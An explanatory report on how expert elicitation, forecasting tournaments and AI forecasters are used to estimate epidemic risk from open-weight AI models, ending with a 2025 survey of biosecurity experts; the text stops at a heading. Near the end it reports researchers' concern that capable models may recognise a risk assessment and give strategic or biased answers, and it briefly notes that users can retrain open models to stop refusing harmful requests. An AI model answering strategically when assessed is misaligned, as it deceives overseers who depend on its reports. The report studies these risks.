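# Expert elicitation and forecasting as evidence about harms from open AI models

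## Why forecasts are used to judge the harms of open models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that encode what a model learned in training. With a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude, the company keeps the weights on its own machines and users send their requests there. DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight. People often call such models "open source", although most developers who publish weights do not publish the training data or code (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

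Open weights let outside researchers study how a model works, and they let a hospital run one without sending patient records to another company. But a few people might use them to do enormous harm, and the debate centers on deliberately caused epidemics. Nobody has direct data on how AI changes the chance of such an epidemic, so policy debate relies on forecasts. In these forecasts, biosecurity specialists and people with a good record of predicting other things give numerical estimates of how likely such an epidemic is and how much likelier AI would make it.

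### A decision nobody can take back

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, listed five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. Two of these are that the developer cannot withdraw access after release and cannot see what people do with the model, which is why the decision to release matters so much. A hosting site can delete its copy, which will deter casual users, but anyone who has the file can keep it and share it. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore focuses assessment on harm after malicious modification.

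A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back afterward. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) count this asymmetry among the defining features of the problem. A company that runs a closed model can launch it cautiously, watch for abuse and tighten the rules, so evidence that arrives after launch is still of some use. With open weights, such evidence helps mainly with the next model, so whoever decides on a release has to rely on a prediction of its harms.

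There is also little time to gather evidence beforehand. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the best open models only several months behind the best closed ones.

### What a release adds

In 2023, researchers had small groups of students with no scientific training question chatbots about planning a biological attack, and concluded that language models would make dangerous agents widely accessible. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) objected in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the study had no baseline, because it did not test how far the same students would have got with a search engine.

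Two quantities answer that objection. *Uplift* is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other tools they already have. *Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds beyond what would exist without it:

marginal risk = P(harm | release) − P(harm | no release)

where P(harm | release) means the probability of the harm given that the release happens. Uplift concerns one person's performance at a task and marginal risk concerns the state of the world, so one can be large while the other is small. A model that helps students a great deal adds almost nothing if an equally capable one is already free to download.

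Kapoor and colleagues built a six-step procedure for assessing marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing an open model adds to what already exists. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes the procedure. The analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and assesses the defenses that exist without them. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk the release adds, assesses how hard that added risk is to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this standard to past studies of seven kinds of misuse and found that most did not clearly assess marginal risk.

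How risky an open model appears depends heavily on what it is compared with. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible at risky biology and cybersecurity tasks, then compared it with other models. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the modified model did worse than o3, the company's closed model. This result is more reassuring about capability than about risk, because OpenAI can monitor and cut off people who use o3, but not people who run an open model themselves. Comparing each new model only with the one before it can also hide how risk accumulates. If ten models each add a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly risk, they add a full point together, though each increase looks negligible. Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation.

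Forecasters usually start from a *baseline risk*, the probability of the harm assuming no further AI capability. This is similar to the second term of the subtraction but not identical, because closed models would keep improving even if one developer withheld its weights.

### Why nobody can run the experiment

A clean test of a release's marginal risk would compare the number of epidemics in two copies of the world, one with the release and one without. The comparison would take many years because bioterrorist attacks have been very rare, as *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) notes. Suppose the true risk of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3% a year. The probability of ten years without one is then 0.997¹⁰, or about 97%. If AI has raised the risk fivefold, to 1.5% a year, that probability is still about 86%. A decade without such an epidemic would therefore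 barely help distinguish between the two levels of risk.

The event in question also has not happened yet and may never happen. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one may occur.

Whether a capable model leads to an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out, and studies don't include these people. Intent is hard to judge even for a company that monitors its own users. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disrupted five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic acknowledged in its assessment that users' purposes are difficult to determine, especially when sophisticated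 actors hide them. The developer of an open model would not have found these five cases because it cannot see its users.

Researchers also cannot test the harm directly, because it would be unethical to help volunteers build a weapon. Bengio and colleagues list further obstacles: legal constraints, the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and "information hazards", meaning knowledge that may do harm when shared. Researchers often use harmless stand-in tasks instead, but these cover only part of the process. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices access to an equipped laboratory for eight weeks, which is about as realistic as any published study. They still left out acquiring materials, setting up the laboratory and combining the separate steps into one project, and they caution against using their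 results to estimate worst-case risk.

### Four kinds of evidence

Regulators still want risk estimates. The European Union, in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, asks the makers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks by "state of the art" methods. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found no consensus on what those methods are. They sort what is available into experimental, historical and expert evidence. The experiments are worth dividing further into tests of a model alone and tests of a person using the model, because the two leave different gaps in the evidence.

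**Benchmarks** are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score a model. Scores in biology are high. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the human specialists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Jackson and colleagues, however, consider a benchmark an indicator that a capability exists, and a poor measure of how likely or how harmful its use would be. A specialist can ask a precise question and spot a wrong answer, but the score doesn't show whether an untrained person could do either, or would ever try.

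**Human trials** go further and measure uplift. The better ones are randomized controlled trials, which assign people by chance to work with or without the AI model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with limited training could perform at or above expert level on computer-based biology tasks with the help of language models. Trials have also grown larger, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one with 527 teams of non-experts, which compared access to an unreleased model with access to the internet. But results go out of date quickly. In late 2024, Peppin and colleagues found no statistically significant uplift in the studies that had an internet-only comparison. Little more than a year later, Bengio and colleagues cited a developer's study that found that a model helped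 substantially with stand-in tasks.

A laboratory trial also can't show how much its result should change estimates of the risk of an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that runs forecasting studies, asked forecasters to judge this. Its paper *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. That estimate depends on what people believe about motives, materials, policing and luck.

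Historical cases supply some of that missing context. The two that come up most are Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, and the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001. They show that many stages lie between an intention and a harm, and Peppin and colleagues stress that access to information is only an early one. Neither case produced an epidemic, and both came long before language models. Newer records may not help much. Jackson and colleagues note that incident reports seldom describe the tools involved, and that as AI becomes part of ordinary practice, it will get harder to find out what attackers can do without it. Someone therefore has to judge how closely the old cases resemble the one people fear.

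**Expert judgment** fills these gaps and is the only one of the four kinds of evidence that addresses the whole path from model to epidemic. But Jackson and colleagues observe that people struggle to give informed estimates without prior data. A forecast therefore partly summarizes the same benchmarks, trials and cases, and shares their flaws. Experts can also interpret the same material very differently. Righetti points to two analysts of nuclear terrorism who used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions.

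### Turning judgment into numbers

Bettelheim and Owens describe a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70% thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. One respondent may take "meaningfully" to mean a tenth more risk and another ten times more, and it is hard to imagine an event that would show either of them wrong. Forecasting research tries to address these problems by asking people for numbers about defined events.

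*Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from people with relevant knowledge. A house buyer does this on a small scale by asking three roofers separately for the lowest, highest and most likely cost of a repair. Without this structure, experts are prone to common mental biases and may follow whoever speaks first.

A *superforecaster* is a generalist with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, where many people forecast the same questions and are scored on the outcomes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) relies on a tournament of 170 people, half of them superforecasters and half specialists. It calls the tournament's forecasts the gold standard on future biological catastrophe, but adds that they are not necessarily correct. That caution seems right, since superforecasters earned their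 reputation on short-term questions, and forecasting a man-made epidemic is very different.

A *conditional forecast* is a probability given on the assumption that something else is true. Someone who says "if it rains on Saturday, there is a 70% chance they will call off the match" has offered no view on whether it will rain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports conditional forecasts in which the median expert put the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

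*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days for which she gave a 70% chance. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes. These are easy to collect for rain, but an epidemic with a 0.3% chance of happening each year would be expected only about once in 333 years.

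### From a probability to a release decision

Before those two figures, 0.3% and 1.5%, can inform a decision about a particular model, somebody must have asked the question well and combined dozens of differing answers into one without distorting them. A policymaker also needs some reason to believe the result. That reason might be the forecasters' accuracy on questions that have already been resolved, provided that accuracy on common events carries over to rare ones.

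Under those assumptions, the increase is 1.2 percentage points a year. The survey counted only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, so the increase amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year (0.012 × 100,000). This figure applies only if AI reaches the stated capability. If the chance of that is one half, the expected increase is half as large.

This calculation covers language models in general, both closed and open. Deciding whether to release a particular model's weights requires an estimate of how much of the increase that release would cause. Suppose, for illustration, that withholding the weights would remove a tenth of the increase. The marginal risk of release would then be 0.12 points, or at least 120 expected deaths a year. The share can't be derived from the two original figures. It could be close to zero if a similar model is already in circulation, or much larger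 than a tenth if this is the first of its kind.

The last step is a rule that turns the estimate into an action, weighing the risk against the benefits of openness. Tse and colleagues propose three zones. The developer releases the full weights in the green zone, restricts or stages access in the yellow zone, and suspends the release in the red zone. Z.AI, the Chinese company that helped write the framework, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, wider access followed, and the company released the full weights only after the safety evaluations. The framework's thresholds rest on an overall judgment of the model's capability, the likely misusers, the setting and society's ability to cope, so a forecast can inform the choice of zone but does not determine it. Tse and colleagues also accept that people with different tolerance for risk will reach different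 conclusions about the same model. When the estimate is very uncertain, the outcome can depend on whether the developer must show that the risk is small or the regulator must show that it is large.

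## How expert judgments are collected, scored and combined

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, which left it unclear what made them experts. Tetlock later asked such people for probabilities and checked them against what happened. Most formal methods for collecting judgments now also ask for numbers, and they differ mainly in which human failing they try to correct.

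### Choosing people and wording questions

Specialists are the natural people to ask about epidemics, and Jackson and colleagues rate domain experts' judgments as the most valid. But few specialists also understand AI well, and a useful estimate requires both kinds of knowledge. Skilled generalist forecasters can partly substitute for them. Participants in a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues thought these forecasters could compete with specialists on some estimation tasks, but left open whether they can judge how much a given AI capability helps with one step of an attack.

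Burgman and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts largely agreed on who would do best, but their rankings poorly predicted performance. This is a reason to recruit a broad group instead of a few experts chosen for their reputations.

The organizer then has to write the questions. Nobody can score a forecast unless people who disagree about the risk will later agree on what happened. "Will there be an AI-enabled epidemic by 2030?" is too vague to score. The organizer has to specify how many deaths make an epidemic, what counts as AI-enabled, whose finding settles it, and what happens to the question if investigators never agree, as they still haven't on the origin of COVID-19. Even routine questions go wrong. In a spring 2026 contest for AI forecasters, the forecasting platform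 Metaculus annulled 30 of 327 questions.

Conditional questions also need a precise condition. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) asked questions about cyberattacks, such as how likely a criminal group with full access to a language model is to develop a given type of malware if a certain task is the hardest coding task the model can solve. They defined "hardest" to mean that the model solves this task and easier ones more than nine times in ten and usually fails at harder ones. Without this definition, one expert might picture a model that solved the task once by luck, and another might picture a model that never fails.

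The answer to a well-defined conditional question can still mislead. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) gives the example of asking whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy under a Republican president helps the Democrats win. The same problem arises when forecasters are asked how likely an epidemic is if a developer withholds a model's weights. Developers may withhold weights when their tests look alarming, so the forecast could be high even if withholding lowers the risk. One remedy is to ask about two worlds that are identical up to the day of the decision.

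### Ranges, reasons and second thoughts

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the *Delphi method* in the 1950s to stop groups from following their most senior or most talkative member. Experts answer a questionnaire alone and anonymously. A coordinator sends back a summary of the answers and reasons, everyone answers again, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial in which seven experts answered a question about military planning. Their answers converged: the largest was a hundred times the smallest in the first round and about twice the smallest in the last. Nobody knew the true answer, so the trial could not test whether the answers had become more accurate.

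Later studies used questions with known answers. Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed these studies in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi groups were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two.

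The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) allows some of the discussion that Delphi removes. Experts estimate alone, discuss their estimates as a group and then revise them, and the organizer combines only the revised figures. The discussion is meant to expose misread questions and missing evidence, and the experts don't have to reach agreement.

IDEA also tries to reduce overconfidence by asking experts for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies in the range. The usual format fixes the confidence level instead, for example by asking for a range that the expert is 80% sure of, and people tend to make such ranges much too narrow. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested the four-step question on epidemiologists, public health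 experts and ecologists. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but less so than they found with the usual format.

Experts choose different confidence levels, so the organizer has to rescale their ranges to a common one. Suppose an expert puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, with a range of 0.1% to 1% and 50% confidence. To get an 80% range, the usual rule stretches each side by 80/50, or 1.6. The top becomes 0.3 + (0.7 × 1.6) = 1.42%. The bottom becomes 0.3 − (0.2 × 1.6) = −0.02%, which is impossible, so the organizer has to cut it off at zero. For very small probabilities, stretching the ratios instead of the differences makes more sense, and here it gives a range of about 0.05% to 2.1%.

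Murray and colleagues give experts historical rates, incident reports and short calibration exercises, and have superforecasters question their reasoning. The work is demanding because a single risk model often has tens of quantities, each of which needs an estimate at about five levels of AI capability. This can take a scarce specialist up to a month of part-time work, and tired people may approve numbers without checking them carefully. To test for this, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before sending the set to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer working in cybersecurity, which has far more past cases for comparison than deliberate epidemics do.

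### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Delphi and IDEA studies usually give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, proposed in 1991 weighting experts by how well they do on test questions. In *Cooke's classical model*, each expert answers the questions of interest and a set of calibration questions, often about ten, from the same field. The organizer knows the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the experts do not.

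For every question the expert gives three values. The truth should have a 5% chance of falling below the lowest, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one, and a 5% chance of exceeding the highest. These values create four intervals, which should catch the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The expert's statistical accuracy is

accuracy = P( χ²₃ > 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ) )

where N is the number of calibration questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in interval i, pᵢ is the share that should have, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. In words, this is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

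Suppose that on ten questions the true answers fell in one expert's four intervals 1, 4, 4 and 1 times. That expert's accuracy score is about 0.83. A second expert, with counts of 4, 1, 2 and 3, scores about 0.0001 because the truth lay outside the stated range seven times out of ten. The organizer multiplies each expert's accuracy score by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, and usually gives no weight to anyone whose accuracy is below a cutoff. The second expert would have almost no influence, regardless of reputation.

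In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) tested performance weights on 33 studies. They computed the weights from most of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on an index that combines accuracy with the narrowness of the ranges. They did so by producing narrower ranges, while equal weights were somewhat more accurate.

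The method depends on good calibration questions. For a man-made epidemic, these would have to come from related subjects such as natural outbreaks or laboratory accidents, and an expert who answers those well may not judge bioterrorism well.

### Tournaments and scoring rules

A forecasting tournament scores people on the forecasts themselves. In the best-known one, which ran from 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency had several teams compete to predict world events. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead, won the tournament and coined the word "superforecaster". The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and the teams were consistently more accurate. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls this the strongest trial evidence on whether people forecast better in teams. Good Judgment is a company that grew out of the project and sells superforecasters'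 work.

A tournament needs a scoring rule that makes it pay to say what one believes. The two standard ones, for a yes-or-no question, are

Brier score = (p − o)²

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better in both.

| Stated probability | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Log, if it happens | Log, if it doesn't |
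|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

To see why honesty pays, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p. The Brier score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes the probability is q, her expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when she reports p = q. If she believes 70%, for example, she expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.30 for 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score. The logarithmic score is also proper, but many natural-looking rules are not. If the penalty were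 the absolute difference between p and o, she would expect 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so she would do better by exaggerating. A contest that rewards only first place can also encourage exaggeration, even under a proper rule, because a bold forecast can improve her chance of winning.

The choice between the Brier score and the logarithmic score matters for small probabilities. If an epidemic occurs, someone who had said 0.1% and someone who had said 1% get nearly the same Brier score, 0.998 and 0.980. Their logarithmic scores differ more, at 6.9 and 4.6. But someone who had said 0% would get an infinitely bad logarithmic score.

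*Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (Hoyt, Bergren and colleagues, 2025) provides real forecasts about infectious disease that can be scored. In November 2024, 114 public health officials and epidemic modelers had five minutes to answer each of two questions about the coming flu season in Pennsylvania. The first was whether most cases would be of the H3 type. As a group, the experts gave a 25% probability to the range that turned out to contain the H3 share, and a simple computer model gave it 6%. The logarithmic scores, where lower is better, are 1.39 for the experts and 2.81 for the model, so the experts did clearly better. The second question was how high hospitalizations would peak. The experts gave 5% to the correct range and the model gave it 7%, so the model did slightly better (2.66 against 3.00).

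The peak was 4,318, more than three times the highest of the previous three seasons, and several experts had written that past peaks were around 1,000. Two questions are too few to establish much, but the experts lost their advantage when the season differed from recent ones, and a deliberate epidemic would differ from them far more.

### Questions that will not resolve in time

A forecast about 2100 can't be scored for decades, so it has to be assessed indirectly. One way is to score the same people on related questions that resolve within a few years, and see whether those who do well give different long-range forecasts from those who do poorly. Another is to check whether a person's answers are consistent. Someone who gives a 0.3% chance of an epidemic without a certain AI capability, a 1.5% chance with it, and a 50% chance that the capability arrives should put the overall chance of an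 epidemic at 0.9% (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.5). If they answer 0.2% instead, at least one of the four numbers is wrong, but this check can't identify which.

*Reciprocal scoring* gives people a reason to think hard about questions that will not resolve. Two groups of skilled forecasters answer the same question, and the organizer scores each person on how well they predict the other group's median. Since the groups can't talk to each other, the best way to predict what other careful people will conclude is to work through the question carefully. Karger and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Reciprocal Scoring*, using questions that did resolve, and found that forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as those scored on the outcomes. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest on threats to humanity, used the method for its long-range questions.

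The weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it penalizes disagreement. Someone who believes the risk is 2% but expects the others to say 0.3% scores best by predicting 0.3%. It also gives everyone a good score if both groups make the same mistake.

### Turning five answers into one

Suppose five people give the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic as 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. There are three common ways to combine these estimates.

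| Rule | Calculation | Result | Expected deaths a year, at 100,000 per epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | the middle answer | 0.3% | 300 |
| Geometric mean | fifth root of the product | about 0.24% | about 240 |
| Arithmetic mean | sum divided by five | about 1.28% | about 1,280 |

The same five opinions therefore support figures that differ more than fivefold.

The arithmetic mean suits decisions about expected harm. If a policymaker thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right, then the mean, 1.28%, is the probability of an epidemic. But the highest estimate, 5%, makes up 78% of the total. If it had been 10%, the mean would be 2.28%.

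The geometric mean makes sense if everyone is estimating the same quantity and their errors are multiplicative, so that being ten times too high is as likely as being ten times too low. Forecasters usually apply it to odds, p/(1 − p), which here still gives 0.24%. The geometric mean is very sensitive to low answers, and a single answer of zero would make the result zero. If the most skeptical person had said 0.00005% instead of 0.005%, the result would fall from 0.24% to 0.09%, although both answers mean "practically never".

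The median is good for reporting what a typical member of the group thinks, since typing errors and grandstanding barely affect it. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to expected harm. A median of 0.3% would stay the same even if the highest answer rose to 50%. The change in the median can also differ from the median change. If a condition raises three people's estimates from 0.1% to 1%, from 0.3% to 0.4% and from 1% to 1.5%, the median rises by 0.7 points, from 0.3% to 1%, but the median of the three increases is 0.5 points.

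Tournament analysts often push the combined forecast further from 50%, reasoning that each person has only part of the evidence, so the group as a whole should be more confident. With epidemic forecasts, this would make a small probability even smaller. The adjustment is hard to justify when everyone has read the same few studies.

Averaging ranges raises a similar problem. If one expert's range is 0.1% to 0.3% and another's is 1% to 5%, averaging the ends gives 0.55% to 2.65%, which excludes everything the first expert considers plausible. Murray and colleagues avoid this with a simulation that picks one expert at random for each run of their risk model and uses that person's answers throughout. The pooled result includes both opinions and preserves the links between each person's answers. Whichever rule a study uses, publishing the individual answers lets readers apply a different one.

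### AI systems as forecasters

Alexander points out that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. An AI system takes far less time and now does about as well on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the two on ForecastBench, which draws half its questions from data series such as share prices and half from prediction markets and similar platforms. In an earlier round, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found superforecasters modestly ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that one, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them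 on market questions.

This came sooner than people expected. In a February 2026 survey described in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030. Many respondents added that beating it would not prove much because of how the benchmark works.

One of their reasons is that the superforecasters' score dates from a single round in July 2024, so comparing it with scores on later questions requires statistical adjustments. Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, which isn't how they normally work. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that the comparison grows less reliable with time and has planned a new human round for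 fall 2026.

Metaculus tests people and AI systems on the same questions at the same time. For a yes-or-no question, its head-to-head score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two teams gave to the actual outcome. In spring 2025, the ten best AI systems trailed ten professional forecasters by 20 points, which means they gave the actual outcomes roughly 18% less probability. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points, or about 0.3% less probability, which is effectively a tie (p = 0.935), although people still took the top four individual places. A team of all 274 AI systems did worse, trailing the professionals by 12 points, which shows how much weak forecasters can worsen a combined forecast.

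De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in late August 2026 in the separate Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and AI systems. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that such systems could not compete with the best people. The news agency AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second.

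Good scores on market questions may also come largely from copying the market price. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price, and Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, compared 527 entries with a forecast that simply repeated the price shown. It found that 442 did significantly worse and that, after a correction for the number of tests, none did demonstrably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

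Without the market price, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, and copying it would have scored about 70.9. These baselines lack the search tools of the leading entries, so they understate what AI can do without the price. But strong scores on market questions partly measure how well a system uses the price, and a question about a man-made epidemic rarely comes with a well-informed one.

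### Whether that skill carries over to epidemic risk

Jackson and colleagues note that benchmarks such as ForecastBench have not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. Many of those questions are conditional. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Specialists Alexander consulted thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but expected gradual improvement.

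Causal questions are harder to test because researchers can't replay real events under different conditions. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, where researchers can check a causal forecast directly by reloading a saved game, changing one thing and seeing what happens.

Epidemic forecasts also depend on how fast AI improves, which the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Alexander counts this forecast as one of a long series of underestimates, though some experts deny that there is anything to explain.

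Researchers have also used AI to simulate a panel of experts. Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.5 write profiles of five cybersecurity specialists, such as a tester who breaks into companies' systems to find their weaknesses. A language model then played each role. It analyzed the benchmark task, set a plausible range, checked its own answer for over- or underconfidence and gave a probability. The researchers took the arithmetic mean of the five probabilities. As expected, the estimates rose with the capability of the AI and of the attacker. When the researchers based the estimates on two benchmarks of similar skills, the results differed by at most 3.6 percentage points.

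None of these checks shows that the numbers are right. When Murray and colleagues compared the simulated panel with two groups of human experts, it agreed closely with only one. Jackson and colleagues point out that when human groups disagree like this, the standard of comparison is itself uncertain. Five roles played by one model are also a much weaker check on each other than five people, because the roles share training data and probably make the same mistakes.

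Asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are is also circular. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models may recognize when they are part of a risk assessment and give biased or strategic answers, which would be hard to detect without outcomes to check them against. They don't reject simulated experts, since human experts are scarce, but they want people to oversee the simulations and researchers to validate them much more thoroughly. They also expect policymakers to trust a panel of people more than a panel of simulations, even if the simulations forecast better.

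## The 2025 survey on language models and epidemic risk

The forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% come from a survey that Bridget Williams, Luca Righetti, Josh Rosenberg and ten colleagues, including Tetlock, published in July 2025. They ran it for the Forecasting Research Institute, which described it as the largest study yet of expert views on how language models might enable the use of bioweapons, though only 68 people took part. One of the policies the researchers asked about was a requirement that the weights of the most advanced models stay closed. The survey is therefore relevant to open models, though less directly than a reader might assume from its headline numbers.

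### Who took part

Forty-six participants were experts in biology or biosecurity, and nearly four in five of them had a doctorate. The experts included faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (a network of synthetic biology researchers), attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at think tanks that work on biosecurity. Twenty-seven reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only and 8 in laboratory biology only. None of these categories covers knowledge of AI, which a forecast about language models also requires.

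The other 22 participants were superforecasters, whom the researchers invited because they had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

According to TIME magazine, participants answered the survey between December 2024 and February 2025. They didn't know that Seth Donoughe, one of the survey's authors, was meanwhile testing AI systems on one of the capabilities they were asked about. Donoughe works at SecureBio, a nonprofit that aims to prevent pandemics.

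### The questions and the median answers

Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again under thirteen hypothetical AI capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* sets these capabilities in the first quarter of 2026, about two years before the forecast year.

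In the best-known condition, participants assumed that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the troubleshooting test, called the Virology Capabilities Test. In another, they assumed that AI performed strongly on long written questions about biological threats. In more direct conditions, they assumed that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make living influenza virus.

| What participants assumed | Median expert forecast for 2028 | Equivalent to one epidemic in |
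|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.3% | 333 years |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% | 67 years |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 80 years |
| The same, with closed weights, protections against jailbreaking, and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 250 years |

Several of the other capabilities also raised the median to about 1.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute says the superforecasters' results were similar to the experts'.

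The baseline of 0.3% is the forecast participants gave with no condition attached, so it already reflects whatever chance they saw of AI reaching these capabilities. To be consistent, someone who forecasts 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes the test can give AI at most a 20% chance of passing, because 20% of 1.5% is already the full 0.3%. Most participants were well within this limit, since they expected AI to reach that level only after 2030.

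The order of the two middle rows is surprising. Half of all non-experts being able to make influenza virus would seem a much more direct danger than a high score on a test, yet the median expert gave it a slightly lower risk. The gap may be noise. With 46 respondents, a standard 95% confidence interval for the median runs roughly from the 17th-lowest answer to the 17th-highest, so replacing a few respondents could easily reverse the order. Or participants may have treated the test score as a sign of overall progress in AI, not just as a measure of one skill.

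A confidence interval of this kind describes how much the median might change with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't measure how far the median might be from the true risk. It also doesn't show the range of the experts' opinions, since 16 of the 46 answers can lie below it and 16 above. When the Forecasting Research Institute later put a similar question to 77 people, the median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of them answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more, a difference of at least a factor of 200.

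### Why a conditional forecast is not an estimate of cause

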